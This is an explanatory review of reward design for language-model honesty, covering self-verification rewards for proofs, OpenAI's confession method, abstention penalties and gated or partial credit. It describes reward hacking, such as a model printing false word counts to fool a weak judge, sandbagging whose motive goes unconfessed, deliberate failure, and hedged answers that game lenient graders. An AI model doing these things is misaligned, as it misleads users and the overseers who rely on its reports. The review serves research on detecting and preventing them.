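Suppose the reward gives a proof weight α and the model's self-analysis weight β, and a real attempt is fully right with probability p and fatally flawed otherwise. The attempt's expected reward is (α + β) × p if the model marks it 1, and β + (α − β) × p if the model marks it 0. A deliberately flawed proof with an honest mark of 0 always earns β.

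If α is at least as large as β, a real attempt marked 0 never earns less than the deliberate failure. If α is smaller than β, it earns less on average unless p is zero. The model then does better than deliberate failure only if it marks its attempt 1 and p is above β/(α + β). With DeepSeek's two weights swapped, that threshold is 0.76. A model with a 60% chance of proving a theorem would then earn an average of 0.60 for trying and marking its attempt 1, and 0.76 for writing an obvious error and pointing it out. Under the actual weights, it would earn 0.60 for the attempt and 0.24 for the deliberate error.

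So the proof must weigh at least as much as the self-report, which is also the limit for a Brier penalty on stated confidence. But this derivation assumes that the self-analysis always gets full marks for quality, and a planted error is much easier to describe than one the model has overlooked. In the worst case, the model can never find the flaws in its real attempts, so it earns nothing for the self-analysis when it marks them 0. It then does best by marking every attempt 1, for an expected reward of p, and deliberate failure has a higher expected reward whenever p is below 0.24. The large weight on the proof keeps this range small but doesn't eliminate it.

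The damage may be limited in practice, because an honest unfinished proof can score at least as high as a sabotaged one. A model that presents its best partial work and correctly identifies a fatal gap also earns 0.24, or 0.62 if the verifier considers the gap minor. DeepSeek tells the model in its prompt that presenting unresolved issues is acceptable.

A model that learns both to write solutions and to judge them can also fail deliberately. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, call this an "Empty Solution Loop", in which the model produces trivially wrong solutions because they are easy to judge.

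### What the self-assigned mark leaves out

R_score uses the absolute error, which favours the extreme nearer to the model's probability estimate. If the model estimates that a proof has a 60% chance of being right and a 40% chance of being fatally flawed, a mark of 1 has an expected R_score of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a mark of 0.5 and 0.4 for a mark of 0. A mark of 1 would still be best if the chance of being right were 51%.

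A score of 1 is honest if it only means that the proof is more likely to pass than fail. But DeepSeek's instructions reserve 1 for proofs in which the model has found no issue. A model that suspects a gap but thinks the proof will probably pass therefore scores best by ignoring that instruction. If the scoring used squared error and the model could report any number, it would score best by reporting 0.6, and the condition on the weights would stay the same.

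A second problem is that the model earns credit for agreeing with the verifier, even when the verifier is wrong. Suppose the model has found a fatal flaw in its proof, and the verifier has probability d of catching it. The proof's score is the same whether or not the model reports the flaw. Reporting it earns the 0.24 for the self-analysis only if the verifier catches the flaw, and denying it earns that credit only if the verifier misses it. Reporting the flaw therefore has the higher expected score only when d is above one half.

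Verifiers miss flaws often enough for this to matter. GPT-5.5 passed about a quarter of the invalid proofs in AdvancedMathBench and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 62%, though Kong and colleagues selected the benchmark's proofs partly for being hard to judge. DeepSeek reduces the risk by running many verifications of difficult proofs, checking the reported flaws, and training the verifier on the results.

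Letting the model's own verdict set its reward would be worse. The model can raise its reward by approving whatever it already writes, so nothing pushes it to write better answers. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) calls this "always-yes collapse". DeepSeek uses a separate verifier while training the proof writer, but the proof writer starts from the verifier's weights, so the two may miss the same errors.

The trained model's self-assessments were useful for picking out better proofs. Shao and colleagues had the model attempt each problem from an International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist 32 times, then picked the proof it had marked highest. These proofs scored well above the average attempt. But the scores came from the verifier that the model had learned to match, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

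### Confessions: a separate score for the report

Many tasks, unlike proofs, have no reliable check on whether the model did what the user wanted. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents a method for such tasks, tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model receives a system message requesting a confession, in which it lists the instructions its answer should have satisfied, assesses whether it satisfied each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. Neither the confession nor its score affects the reward for the answer.

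OpenAI keeps the reward for the answer separate from the reward for the report because penalizing confessions can make denial the better choice for the model. Suppose the model has cheated, and the judge believes an honest confession 90% of the time and a denial 50% of the time. If a convincing report earns one point, confessing earns 0.9 points on average and denying earns 0.5. If the developer deducts C points from the answer's reward whenever the model confesses, confessing earns 0.9 − C, so denying earns more once C exceeds 0.4. Also deducting C for every denial the judge disbelieves raises the threshold to 0.8, but denying still earns more above it. The Center for AI Safety's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* likewise warns that confessions may lose their value if developers use them to train away bad behaviour.

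Training can penalize a model for admitting failure even when nobody intends it. If one reward covers a whole response, a failed attempt lowers the probability of everything in it, including the sentence that admits the failure. In a pilot with three pairs of training runs, Feng and colleagues shielded the admission from this effect, and the admission rate rose by an average of 19 percentage points.

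Separate rewards also remove the incentive for deliberate failure. The confession's score doesn't affect the answer's reward, so the model can't gain by misbehaving in order to have something easy to confess. Unlike with DeepSeek's reward, this holds however the two scores are weighted. But the same network produces both outputs, so training the confession could still change the answers indirectly. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporting in an adapter, a small set of extra model weights that is inactive while the model writes its main answer.

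Separation doesn't explain why the model wouldn't deceive the confession judge as well. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, OpenAI's follow-up, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that telling the truth is usually the easier way to earn the confession reward. Take a programming task on which the model has a 10% chance of passing the tests honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Tricking the grader earns more reward on average. Suppose a false confession would also fool its judge half the time. An honest confession would still earn more on average if the judge can confirm it more than half the time, which should be easy when the model can show exactly how it cheated.

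The argument depends on the judge reading the admission. A flaw that is hard to find may be easy to confirm once someone points to it. DeepSeek's verifier scores the proof without seeing the self-analysis, so an admission can't help it find a flaw it would otherwise miss.

### How well confessions work

OpenAI tested the argument by training a model with a weak judge that scored both its answers and its confessions. The task was to write a text in which each sentence had a set number of words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to trick it by printing the required number, such as "(12)", after sentences of a different length. The judge became worse at spotting these failures as training went on. The confessions, however, became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly 100% of its failures.

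The result supports the hypothesis in a favourable case, because a wrong word count is easy to confirm once the model has admitted it. A subtle bias in a long analysis might not be easy to confirm, even after the model admits it.

Across OpenAI's tests, which it designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases (the false-negative rate). The share of its misbehaviour that it didn't confess to also depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be 5.5% if the model misbehaved in 80% of cases, and 22% if it misbehaved in 20%.

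OpenAI attributes almost all the misses to genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed. The follow-up compared confessions before and after a newer training run. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to admit it outright, whereas before training it had often said it was unsure. This is an improvement, but it may come more from thoroughness than from honesty. A harder test would start with a model that lies in its confessions.

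Sandbagging, or doing badly on a test on purpose, was an exception. In this test, the model was told that its developer wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, the model was less likely to confess fully. Barak and colleagues found that in most of the cases where it didn't confess fully, it admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explain that it had done so to avoid exceeding the threshold.

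In the online discussion of the post, a reader objected that this is worse than a gap in coverage, because training had made evidence of misalignment harder to obtain. Barak, Wu and colleagues agreed that confessions currently reveal a model's actions better than its motives, and said the method needs more study before deployment. Part of the drop may depend on whether the definition of sandbagging includes the motive. But the motive distinguishes sandbagging from an ordinary mistake, so a confession that omits it leaves out the most important fact.

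### Should bad behaviour keep its reward?

A model that cheats and then confesses collects both rewards, so training continues to reinforce the cheating. Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line where the culprit can turn himself in, claim the reward and keep the loot. OpenAI accepts this objection to confessions: "They do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it." It presents them as a monitoring tool for use alongside other safety methods.

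Developers can still act on confessions, and another reader suggested treating them as bug reports about training tasks and graders. If a model confesses that it passed a test by printing a false word count, the developer can repair the grader so that the trick no longer earns reward, whether or not a model confesses to it. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) found, in a mathematical model of training, that penalizing detected cheating can favour concealment, while removing the reward for all cheating does not.

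Misbehaviour that the judge would almost never notice is a harder problem. One commenter imagined a model that has subtly tampered with a measurement. The judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing the tampering unaided, and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it as inaccurate. If a detected omission and a misunderstood explanation are penalized equally, the model does best by confessing to a few small faults and leaving out the tampering. Barak and colleagues replied that they were giving the judge more computing power and penalizing omissions heavily. With the commenter's figures, the penalty for a detected omission would have to be more than 50 times the penalty for a misunderstood explanation before the model did better by reporting the tampering.

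Rewarding models too heavily for admitting errors can produce false admissions. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained two models to judge whether programs were correct. A verdict of "correct" earned b points without any check, and a verdict of "buggy" earned r points if the model supplied an input on which the program failed. If the model can find such an input with probability p, honesty about a buggy program has the higher expected reward when p × r is greater than b. In their experiments, which also covered logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run above this threshold ended in a collapse of honesty. But when p × r was three times b, the two code models accepted only 45% and 52% of the correct programs.

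## Do language models guess and hedge when graders reward it?

The simplest report a model can make about its own answer is whether it gives one. If a grader gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, declining never scores, so training should teach the model to guess. If the grader accepts any list that contains a right answer, training should teach the model to hedge by listing several. In experiments, models trained on such a score mostly behave as the theory predicts, but models that are only told the scoring rule in a prompt often don't.

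### Why right-or-wrong grading favours a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues trace confident falsehoods to two sources in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026; argument first circulated in 2025 as *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). The first source is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. For example, birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer the ones it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

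Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but right-or-wrong grading discourages it. An abstention always scores 0. Since some answer must be right, the model's best guess has some chance of scoring 1, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even WildBench may score an abstention below a flawed answer, because its ten-point scale gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors.

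The classic remedy is a penalty for errors. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong one lose L points and an abstention earn 0. If the model's best answer is right with probability p, answering has an expected score of

p − L(1 − p),

which is positive when p is above L/(1 + L). Call this threshold t. Solving for the penalty gives L = t/(1 − t), so a developer who wants answers only above 50% confidence should deduct 1 point for an error. For 75% the penalty is 3 points, and for 90% it is 9.

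Paying t points for an abstention and nothing for an error creates the same incentive. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rescaled version that pays 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, so the expected value of answering is p − t. Answering is then equivalent to taking the matched bet from which Tan and colleagues' confidence rewards can be built. If a model follows its incentives, its choice therefore shows only whether its confidence is above or below t.

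### What an accuracy score leaves out

Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked each question plainly, then again with an instruction never to abstain:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, asked plainly | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, asked plainly | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told never to abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
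| o4-mini, told never to abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the plain version, o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 percentage points higher, but its error rate is also 56 percentage points higher. If accuracy alone counts, o4-mini ranks first, but a penalty of about 0.08 points per error would reverse the ranking.

GPT-5-mini tended to abstain on questions it would have got wrong. It was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer. Telling it never to abstain raised its share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9 points. If its other answers stayed roughly the same, only about 9% of the extra guesses were right.

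A second test shows how judging models only by accuracy can discourage developers from using a helpful safeguard. The researchers had four frontier models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This lowered accuracy for all four models, including GPT-5, which fell from 0.49 to 0.42. But GPT-5's score with a one-point penalty for each error rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

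### Do models respond when told the penalty?

Kalai and colleagues also ran the four models with the scoring rule written into the prompt. The table gives average scores with a one-point penalty, without the double check:

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four models did better when they knew the rule, and with one exception they abstained more each time the stated threshold went up. But they didn't abstain nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, every model averaged below zero, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

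Two other groups found that models barely respond to penalties for wrong answers. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 frontier models that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for each error on school mathematics, medical questions and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a 10% error rate and a 100-point penalty, a model that answers every question loses an average of about 9 points per question.

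Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, asked ten models to state their confidence as well. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67% when penalties were 10 or more. At a penalty of 10, answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above 91%, but the model still mostly answered. Its decisions matched its stated confidence in only 26% of cases. Telling models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

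Wang and colleagues then decided for the models when to answer, withholding every answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold. Average scores rose for all ten models, so the stated confidences held useful information that the models hadn't used. But all ten averages were still below zero because the models were badly overconfident about these questions.

Wording may explain part of the disagreement. Kalai and colleagues' prompt stated the confidence below which the model should abstain. The prompts used by Mohamadi and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues gave only the penalty, so the model had to work out the threshold. The questions also differed, and gaps in factual knowledge may be easier for a model to detect than errors in its reasoning.

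Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of the threshold from that of the wording. He took 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and gave them Kalai and colleagues' rule with different thresholds. In half of the conditions he added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained on average:

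| Prompt | No rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line changed the models' behaviour greatly, but changing the threshold had almost no effect. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less when the penalty for errors rose. For one version, 40% of the questions got decisions that no fixed belief could justify, such as declining to answer at a low threshold but answering at a higher one.

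The models' uncertainty about their own knowledge doesn't fully explain this. Moon also showed them a candidate answer, told them the probability that it was right, and asked whether they would give it. On a scale where a model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1 and one that ignores the threshold scores 0, they averaged 0.04. The larger Qwen3-14B scored 0.46. But when it had to judge its own answers in the format with the extra line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed its abstention rate by only 3.4 percentage points.

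The frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' test probably did respond to the stakes to some extent, since both their scores and their abstention rates improved. On similar questions, Moon's four finished models abstained no more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75. But his results are a reason not to assume that a model with a high abstention rate is following the rule. He cites an experiment from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) in which GPT-4o was told to answer whenever it was at least 10% confident, yet declined 47% of the questions. If those questions had four options, as in that paper's main abstention test, even a blind guess would have had a 25% chance of being right, which is above the 10% threshold.

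### Training on the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues then trained models with the penalty in the reward. They used Qwen3-1.7B and a set of logic puzzles, allowed abstention in every prompt, and varied the penalty for errors. With no penalty, which is ordinary RLVR, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones, and its error rate fell below 2%.

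This is the best evidence that right-or-wrong rewards lead models to guess, because the reward was almost the only thing that changed. The run without a penalty also needed slightly different settings to keep its output in the right format. The effect was smaller but still clear for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics. As the penalty rose from 0 to 10, wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75% and abstentions rose from almost none to 34%.

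Training can also make a model decline too often. With a penalty of 20, the puzzle model learned to decline every puzzle and scored 0. The model trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.56 per puzzle when the researchers scored it with the penalty of 20, so answering some puzzles would have scored higher than declining them all.

None of these studies produced a single model that followed whatever penalty it was told. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on a random mix of penalties, each stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate varied by 8 percentage points with the penalty, compared with 34 across models trained on one penalty each. Moon fine-tuned a model on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the looser threshold of 0.3, which it hadn't seen in training. Asking it to reply in a few words raised the share it answered at 0.75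 from 1% to over 93%. After training on four thresholds, the model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same request for a short reply still removed its caution.

### Is benchmark grading really the cause?

Rewarding accuracy can produce guessing, but this doesn't show that benchmarks made released models guess. *Paper close reading why language models hallucinate*, a blog post whose author had read only the preprint's abstract and introduction, asks why hallucinations have become rarer in leading models while their benchmark scores kept rising. If developers trained mainly to maximize those scores, one might expect hallucinations to have become more common.

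GPT-5-mini strengthens the objection. OpenAI released it even though it declines 63% of SimpleQA questions and so has lower accuracy than its predecessor. It guesses on nearly every question when told never to abstain, so a developer can apparently have a model that is cautious in ordinary use and guesses in tests. Kalai and colleagues accept that hallucination rates have fallen substantially. They are best read as identifying a pressure that developers have to work against, without measuring its strength.

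The blog post's other main objection concerns graders that make mistakes. A human rater or reward model that can't check a fact may reward a plausible falsehood over "I don't know", even when the model could have known better. Adding an error penalty wouldn't help there, because the grader wouldn't recognize the error. Moon found a pattern that fits a cause other than right-or-wrong grading. In all four model families he studied, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was higher after training on preferences between responses, by 9 percentage points on average, while accuracy barely changed. (The same stage improved the models' scores under the stated rule, so more overconfidence on one test didn't mean worse decisions on another.)

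The post's author also repeated one of the preprint's examples, asking models for Adam Kalai's birthday. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 answered that they didn't know. DeepSeek's chat model made up dates, but stopped when the prompt gave it the option of saying it didn't know. One question is weak evidence, but the result agrees with Moon's finding that mentioning this option makes a large difference.

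Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* accepts that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucinations but objects on commercial grounds that they would spoil the user's experience. If users prefer confident answers, they too reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a different limit, that real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. Their scheme also allows only for right, wrong and declined answers, so it has no place for "I would guess" or a partly correct reply.

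### How a bonus lowers the threshold

Now suppose the answer has several parts. Each right part earns 1 point, each wrong part loses L points, and each part the model declines to answer earns 0. The grader adds a bonus of B points only if the model answers every part correctly.

Suppose the model has answered all the parts except one. Its best guess for that part is right with probability p, and the others are all right with probability Q. If the last part is independent of the others, guessing changes the expected score by

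p − L(1 − p) + BQp.

This is positive when p is above

L/(1 + L + BQ).

Take three parts, two of which the model is 90% sure of, so that Q = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With a penalty of 1 and a bonus of 3, the threshold is 1/4.43, or about 0.23. Without the bonus it would be 0.5. The table shows other cases with the same bonus:

| Penalty for an error | No bonus | Bonus of 3, Q = 0.2 | Bonus of 3, Q = 0.81 |
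|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

Under an all-or-nothing bonus, the better the model knows the rest of the answer, the more it gains by bluffing on the part it doesn't know. This is a problem because a reader who sees two solid parts has good reason to trust the third.

A larger penalty can't fully fix this. To bring the threshold back to 0.5 when Q is 0.81, the developer must raise the penalty from 1 to 3.43. But the same penalty sets the threshold at about 0.77 when Q is close to zero, so the model would decline parts it is 70% sure of. The right penalty depends on how confident the model is about the other parts, which the developer doesn't know in advance.

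If the parts aren't independent, Q should be the probability that all the others are correct given that this one is. The threshold falls further when parts tend to be correct together. In the extreme case, where a correct guess guarantees that everything else is correct, the threshold in the example falls to 0.20.

The bonus also discourages partial honesty, because admitting ignorance on any part forfeits it. Suppose the model is certain of one part and has a 40% chance on each of two independent others, with the same penalty of 1 and bonus of 3. Guessing only one of them loses 0.2 points on average and can't win the bonus. Guessing both loses 0.4 on the separate parts but wins the bonus 16% of the time, which adds 0.48 on average, for a net gain of 0.08. The model therefore scores best on average by guessing both, although without the bonus it would do best by declining both.

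Gated credit has the same effect. If the other parts of an answer count only when one part is right, and then add V points in total on average, guessing that part raises the expected score whenever the model's confidence in it is above L/(1 + L + V). For example, a report might have a headline and five details that count only if the headline is right, in which case each detail is 90% likely to be right too. With a penalty of L = 1, each detail then adds 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points on average, so V is 4 and the model does best by guessing the headline at any confidence above about 17%.

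These thresholds are predictions about trained models. All the abstention experiments above scored single answers, and none trained a model on gated multi-part forecasts and measured how far its reports departed from its beliefs. Since models often ignore a stated rule, writing a bonus into a prompt might do little, but Mohamadi and colleagues' results suggest that training a model on the bonus would have more effect.

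### Lists and vague answers

A model that is allowed to give several answers can also avoid committing to one. Suppose a user asks which engineer designed a bridge, and the model assigns a probability of 0.45 to Adams, 0.30 to Baker and 0.15 to Clark. If the grader gives one point to any reply containing the right name, answering "Adams" has an expected score of 0.45, while listing all three has an expected score of 0.90. Adding a fourth name with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score to 0.91, so the model does best by listing as many names as it can.

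Moon used one such grader as a check on his main grader, a language model. It marks a reply as right if the expected answer appears in it as a whole phrase, unless the first sentence contains an abstention. A reply naming ten engineers would pass if one of them was the expected answer. Moon compared the two graders on 60 replies that they graded differently. The phrase-matcher's grades matched carefully checked labels on 10% of these replies, and the language model's on 87%.

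A penalty for each name changes the incentive. If the grader deducts c points per name and awards 1 point for the right one, adding a name raises the expected score only if its probability of being right is above c. With a penalty of 0.2, the best list is Adams and Baker, with an expected score of 0.35, compared with 0.25 for Adams alone and 0.30 for all three names. This is the abstention rule applied to one name at a time, so a model with no candidate above 20% does best by leaving the list empty.

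Whether a list is honest depends on what the user takes it to mean. "Probably Adams, possibly Baker or Clark" reports the model's beliefs accurately, and a doctor who asks for the possible diagnoses wants that kind of answer. The model is gaming the grader when the question asks for one answer and it adds names only because the grader doesn't penalize extra ones. It then scores as if it knew who designed the bridge 90% of the time, while a user who needs one name gets the right one at most 45% of the time. A vague answer can also game the grader. "In the nineteenth century" is honest if that is all the model knows, but it is a hedge if the model has a good idea of the year and gives only the century because the grader accepts it.

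Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to give lists on purpose. In one task the model read a patient's symptoms and had to name three different diagnoses, earning a point for each one in the reference set of plausible conditions. The table compares this with ordinary training on one answer:

| Training | Response | Right diagnoses per case | First answer right |
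|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | One diagnosis, sampled three times | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| One answer | List of three | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Three answers | List of three | 0.79 | 0.42 |

Credit for the whole list raised the number of right diagnoses from 0.62 to 0.79, while the accuracy of the first answer fell from 0.50 to 0.42. (For the separate samples, the "first answer" is one picked at random.) The reward gives the same credit in any order, so the model has no reason to put the most likely diagnosis first. However, the request for a list may account for the whole drop, because the model trained on single answers also fell to 0.42 when the prompt asked it for three. First-answer accuracy stayed at 0.19 on trivia questions with missing information and rose from 0.29 to 0.49 on programming tasks.

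Because the list always has three entries, the model must fill the third place even when every remaining candidate has almost no chance of being right. Without a stated confidence, a reader can't tell such an entry from a plausible one. Puri and colleagues therefore also trained a version that states a confidence for each answer, adding the average Brier penalty as in RLCR. Each answer can earn a full point but adds only a third of its Brier penalty, so the model never scores higher by being wrong on purpose, and it scores best by giving each answer its true probability.

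This worked well on the diagnoses, where the average gap between the confidence in the first answer and its accuracy was only 0.01, but not on the trivia questions. There, the model tended to give its three answers confidences adding up to 100%, which implied that the right answer was almost certainly among them, when it was among them less than 30% of the time. The score rewarded honest confidences, but Puri and colleagues attribute the failure to a strong habit from before the training, which the model didn't explore enough to break.

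Puri and colleagues asked for lists, so their results show that a model can learn to fill one well, but not whether it would start listing answers without being asked in order to exploit a lenient grader. To test that, a developer could ask for a single answer, reward any reply that contains the right one, and count how many answers the model gives as training goes on.

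## Why do developers gate rewards or pay only for complete success?

Scoring each part of an answer separately avoids many of the misreports described so far, but it has drawbacks. A model can collect points for the easy parts without solving the task, get stuck on half-right answers, or receive too little reward for working on the hard parts. Gates and all-or-nothing rewards can reduce these problems. They mostly help the model find right answers, and they conflict with honest reporting mainly when the model is still uncertain when it answers.

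### Points that a model can collect without solving the task

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a training run in which reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma advises developers who see this pattern to check the reward's components first. If the reward has several objectives and the model has learned to exploit them, he recommends gating the reward on correctness, as he did for an agent that answers questions by searching.

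A summed reward can rise while accuracy falls. For example, a hypothetical search agent might earn 1 point for a right answer and 0.3 points each for citing sources, running several searches and following a format. Early in training, it is right 40% of the time and earns one of the three extras on average, for an average reward of 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.70. Later, it spends most of its limited space on the extras. It then earns all three but is right only 20% of the time, and its average reward rises to 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.10.

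Suppose instead that the extras count only if the answer is right, and that the agent earns them equally often with right and wrong answers. Its early behaviour then scores 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.52 and its later behaviour 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.38, so training no longer favours the change. Even with the gate, training would still favour halving accuracy if the extras more than doubled the value of a right answer, from 1.3 to over 2.6 points.

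A developer could also drop the extra rewards and score only the answer, but the extras may be useful. Verma found that training collapsed with a reward for the answer alone but not with a reward that had several components. Verma also found that without rewards for behaviour, the agent called its search tools excessively.

Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, use a gate to reward the reasoning behind answers to questions about images. Their program compares the result of each step in the model's solution with the results in a reference solution, and the total reward is

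0.10 × F + 0.25 × C + 0.75 × C × S × (1 + 0.15 × K).

F is 1 if the response has the right format, C is 1 if the final answer is correct, and S is the share of the model's steps that match the reference. K is 1 if the last step agrees with the final answer. Because C multiplies S, matching steps earn nothing when the final answer is wrong.

Suppose one response matches the reference on nine of ten steps but ends with a wrong answer. Another takes a different route, matches on three of ten steps and gets the right answer. In both, the format is right and the last step agrees with the answer given. Without the gate on S, the wrong response would score 0.88 and the right one 0.61. The gate lowers the wrong response's score to 0.10 and leaves the right one's unchanged.

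The gate prevents a response with a wrong answer from earning credit for its steps, but the reward still favours imitating the reference. A right answer with no matching steps scores 0.35, while one that follows the reference throughout scores 1.21, even if both derivations are valid. The gate also denies a struggling model credit for steps when it might need it most. If all eight responses to a problem have the right format and a wrong answer, they all score 0.10, and the model learns nothing from the differences between them.

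The full training method raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points on average over the original models. The comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect, because the method also included other kinds of training and no version left out only the gate.

The evidence is more direct for a gate that works step by step. In *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split hard mathematics problems into four subproblems, the last of which was the original problem. The model being trained had to answer all four in one response. It earned credit only up to its first mistake, so a response marked (1, 1, 0, 1) received credit of (1, 1, 0, 0). Jiang and colleagues worried that if each subproblem were credited separately, the model could take a shortcut and earn points on later subproblems without solving the earlier ones.

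They tested the rule on a 4-billion-parameter model. The table shows its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the original problems | 40.3% |
| Subproblems, each credited separately | 41.9% |
| Subproblems shown, but only the last one credited | 43.9% |
| Subproblems, with credit up to the first mistake | 44.2% |

Crediting each answer separately did worse than ignoring the first three and crediting only the last, which supports the worry about shortcuts. But gated partial credit beat crediting only the last answer by just 0.3 points, and it did worse on one of the five benchmarks. Gating can also withhold deserved credit. In the example, the model solved the original problem and earned nothing, and Jiang and colleagues note that a badly written subproblem can block credit for everything after it. To limit this, they have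 the model attempt only the original problem in half of its responses, with ordinary credit for a right answer.

These gates help a model find right answers, but they conflict with honesty when one of the gated parts is a statement of belief. If the search agent earned 1 minus the Brier score of its stated confidence only when its answer was right, it would do best by always stating 100%. The developer should leave the confidence score outside the gate, as RLCR does. Gating credit for one answer on another can also distort the gated answer if the model is unsure of it, as in the merger example.

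### When partial credit stalls learning

Policy gradient methods, such as GRPO, give a model the most feedback about answers it already gives often. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when some of those common answers are only partly correct.

In the simplest version of their analysis, each possible answer has a number called a logit, and raising the logit makes the answer more likely. Training changes the logit of an answer y at the rate

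π(y) × (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) is its reward, and V is the model's current average reward. An answer with a better-than-average reward becomes more attractive, but slowly if the model rarely gives it.

One of their simulations gives the best answer a reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8, and all other answers −1. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.01 for the best answer, 0.20 for the mediocre one, and 0.01 for each of 79 poor ones. Its average reward is then −0.62. The last column shows the rates if the mediocre answer also earned −1, which would lower the average to −0.98:

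| Answer | Probability | Rate with partial credit | Rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| Mediocre | 0.20 | 0.284 | −0.004 |
| Each poor answer | 0.01 | −0.004 | −0.0002 |

With partial credit, the mediocre answer's logit grows more than 17 times as fast as the best answer's. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the best answer at first becomes less likely, even though it has the highest reward. By the time the model gives the mediocre answer nearly every time, the average reward is close to 0.8. The best answer then earns only 0.2 more than average, and the model almost never gives it, so learning nearly stops. Without partial credit, only the best answer's logit grows.

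Shang and colleagues proved that partial credit can delay learning for an arbitrarily long time if the best answer starts out rare enough. Their proof assumes a single prompt, exactly computed updates, and answers so unrelated that raising one's logit doesn't directly change another's. If the mediocre and best answers are similar, training on the mediocre one can also raise the best one's logit, so the delay need not occur. If training on the mediocre answer instead lowers that logit, the model may never reach the best answer.

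They then trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow pairs of writing constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint the response satisfied, and the other gave one point only if it satisfied both. When the model at first satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, the half points could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When the model at first satisfied the two constraints about equally often, both rewards usually worked.

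The harm probably happens while the model is still learning the easy constraint. Once every response satisfies it, the rewards are 0.5 or 1 under partial credit and 0 or 1 under the all-or-nothing rule. GRPO usually subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which makes the two training signals the same. If learning has stalled by then, it is probably because the model has almost stopped producing responses that satisfy the hard constraint.

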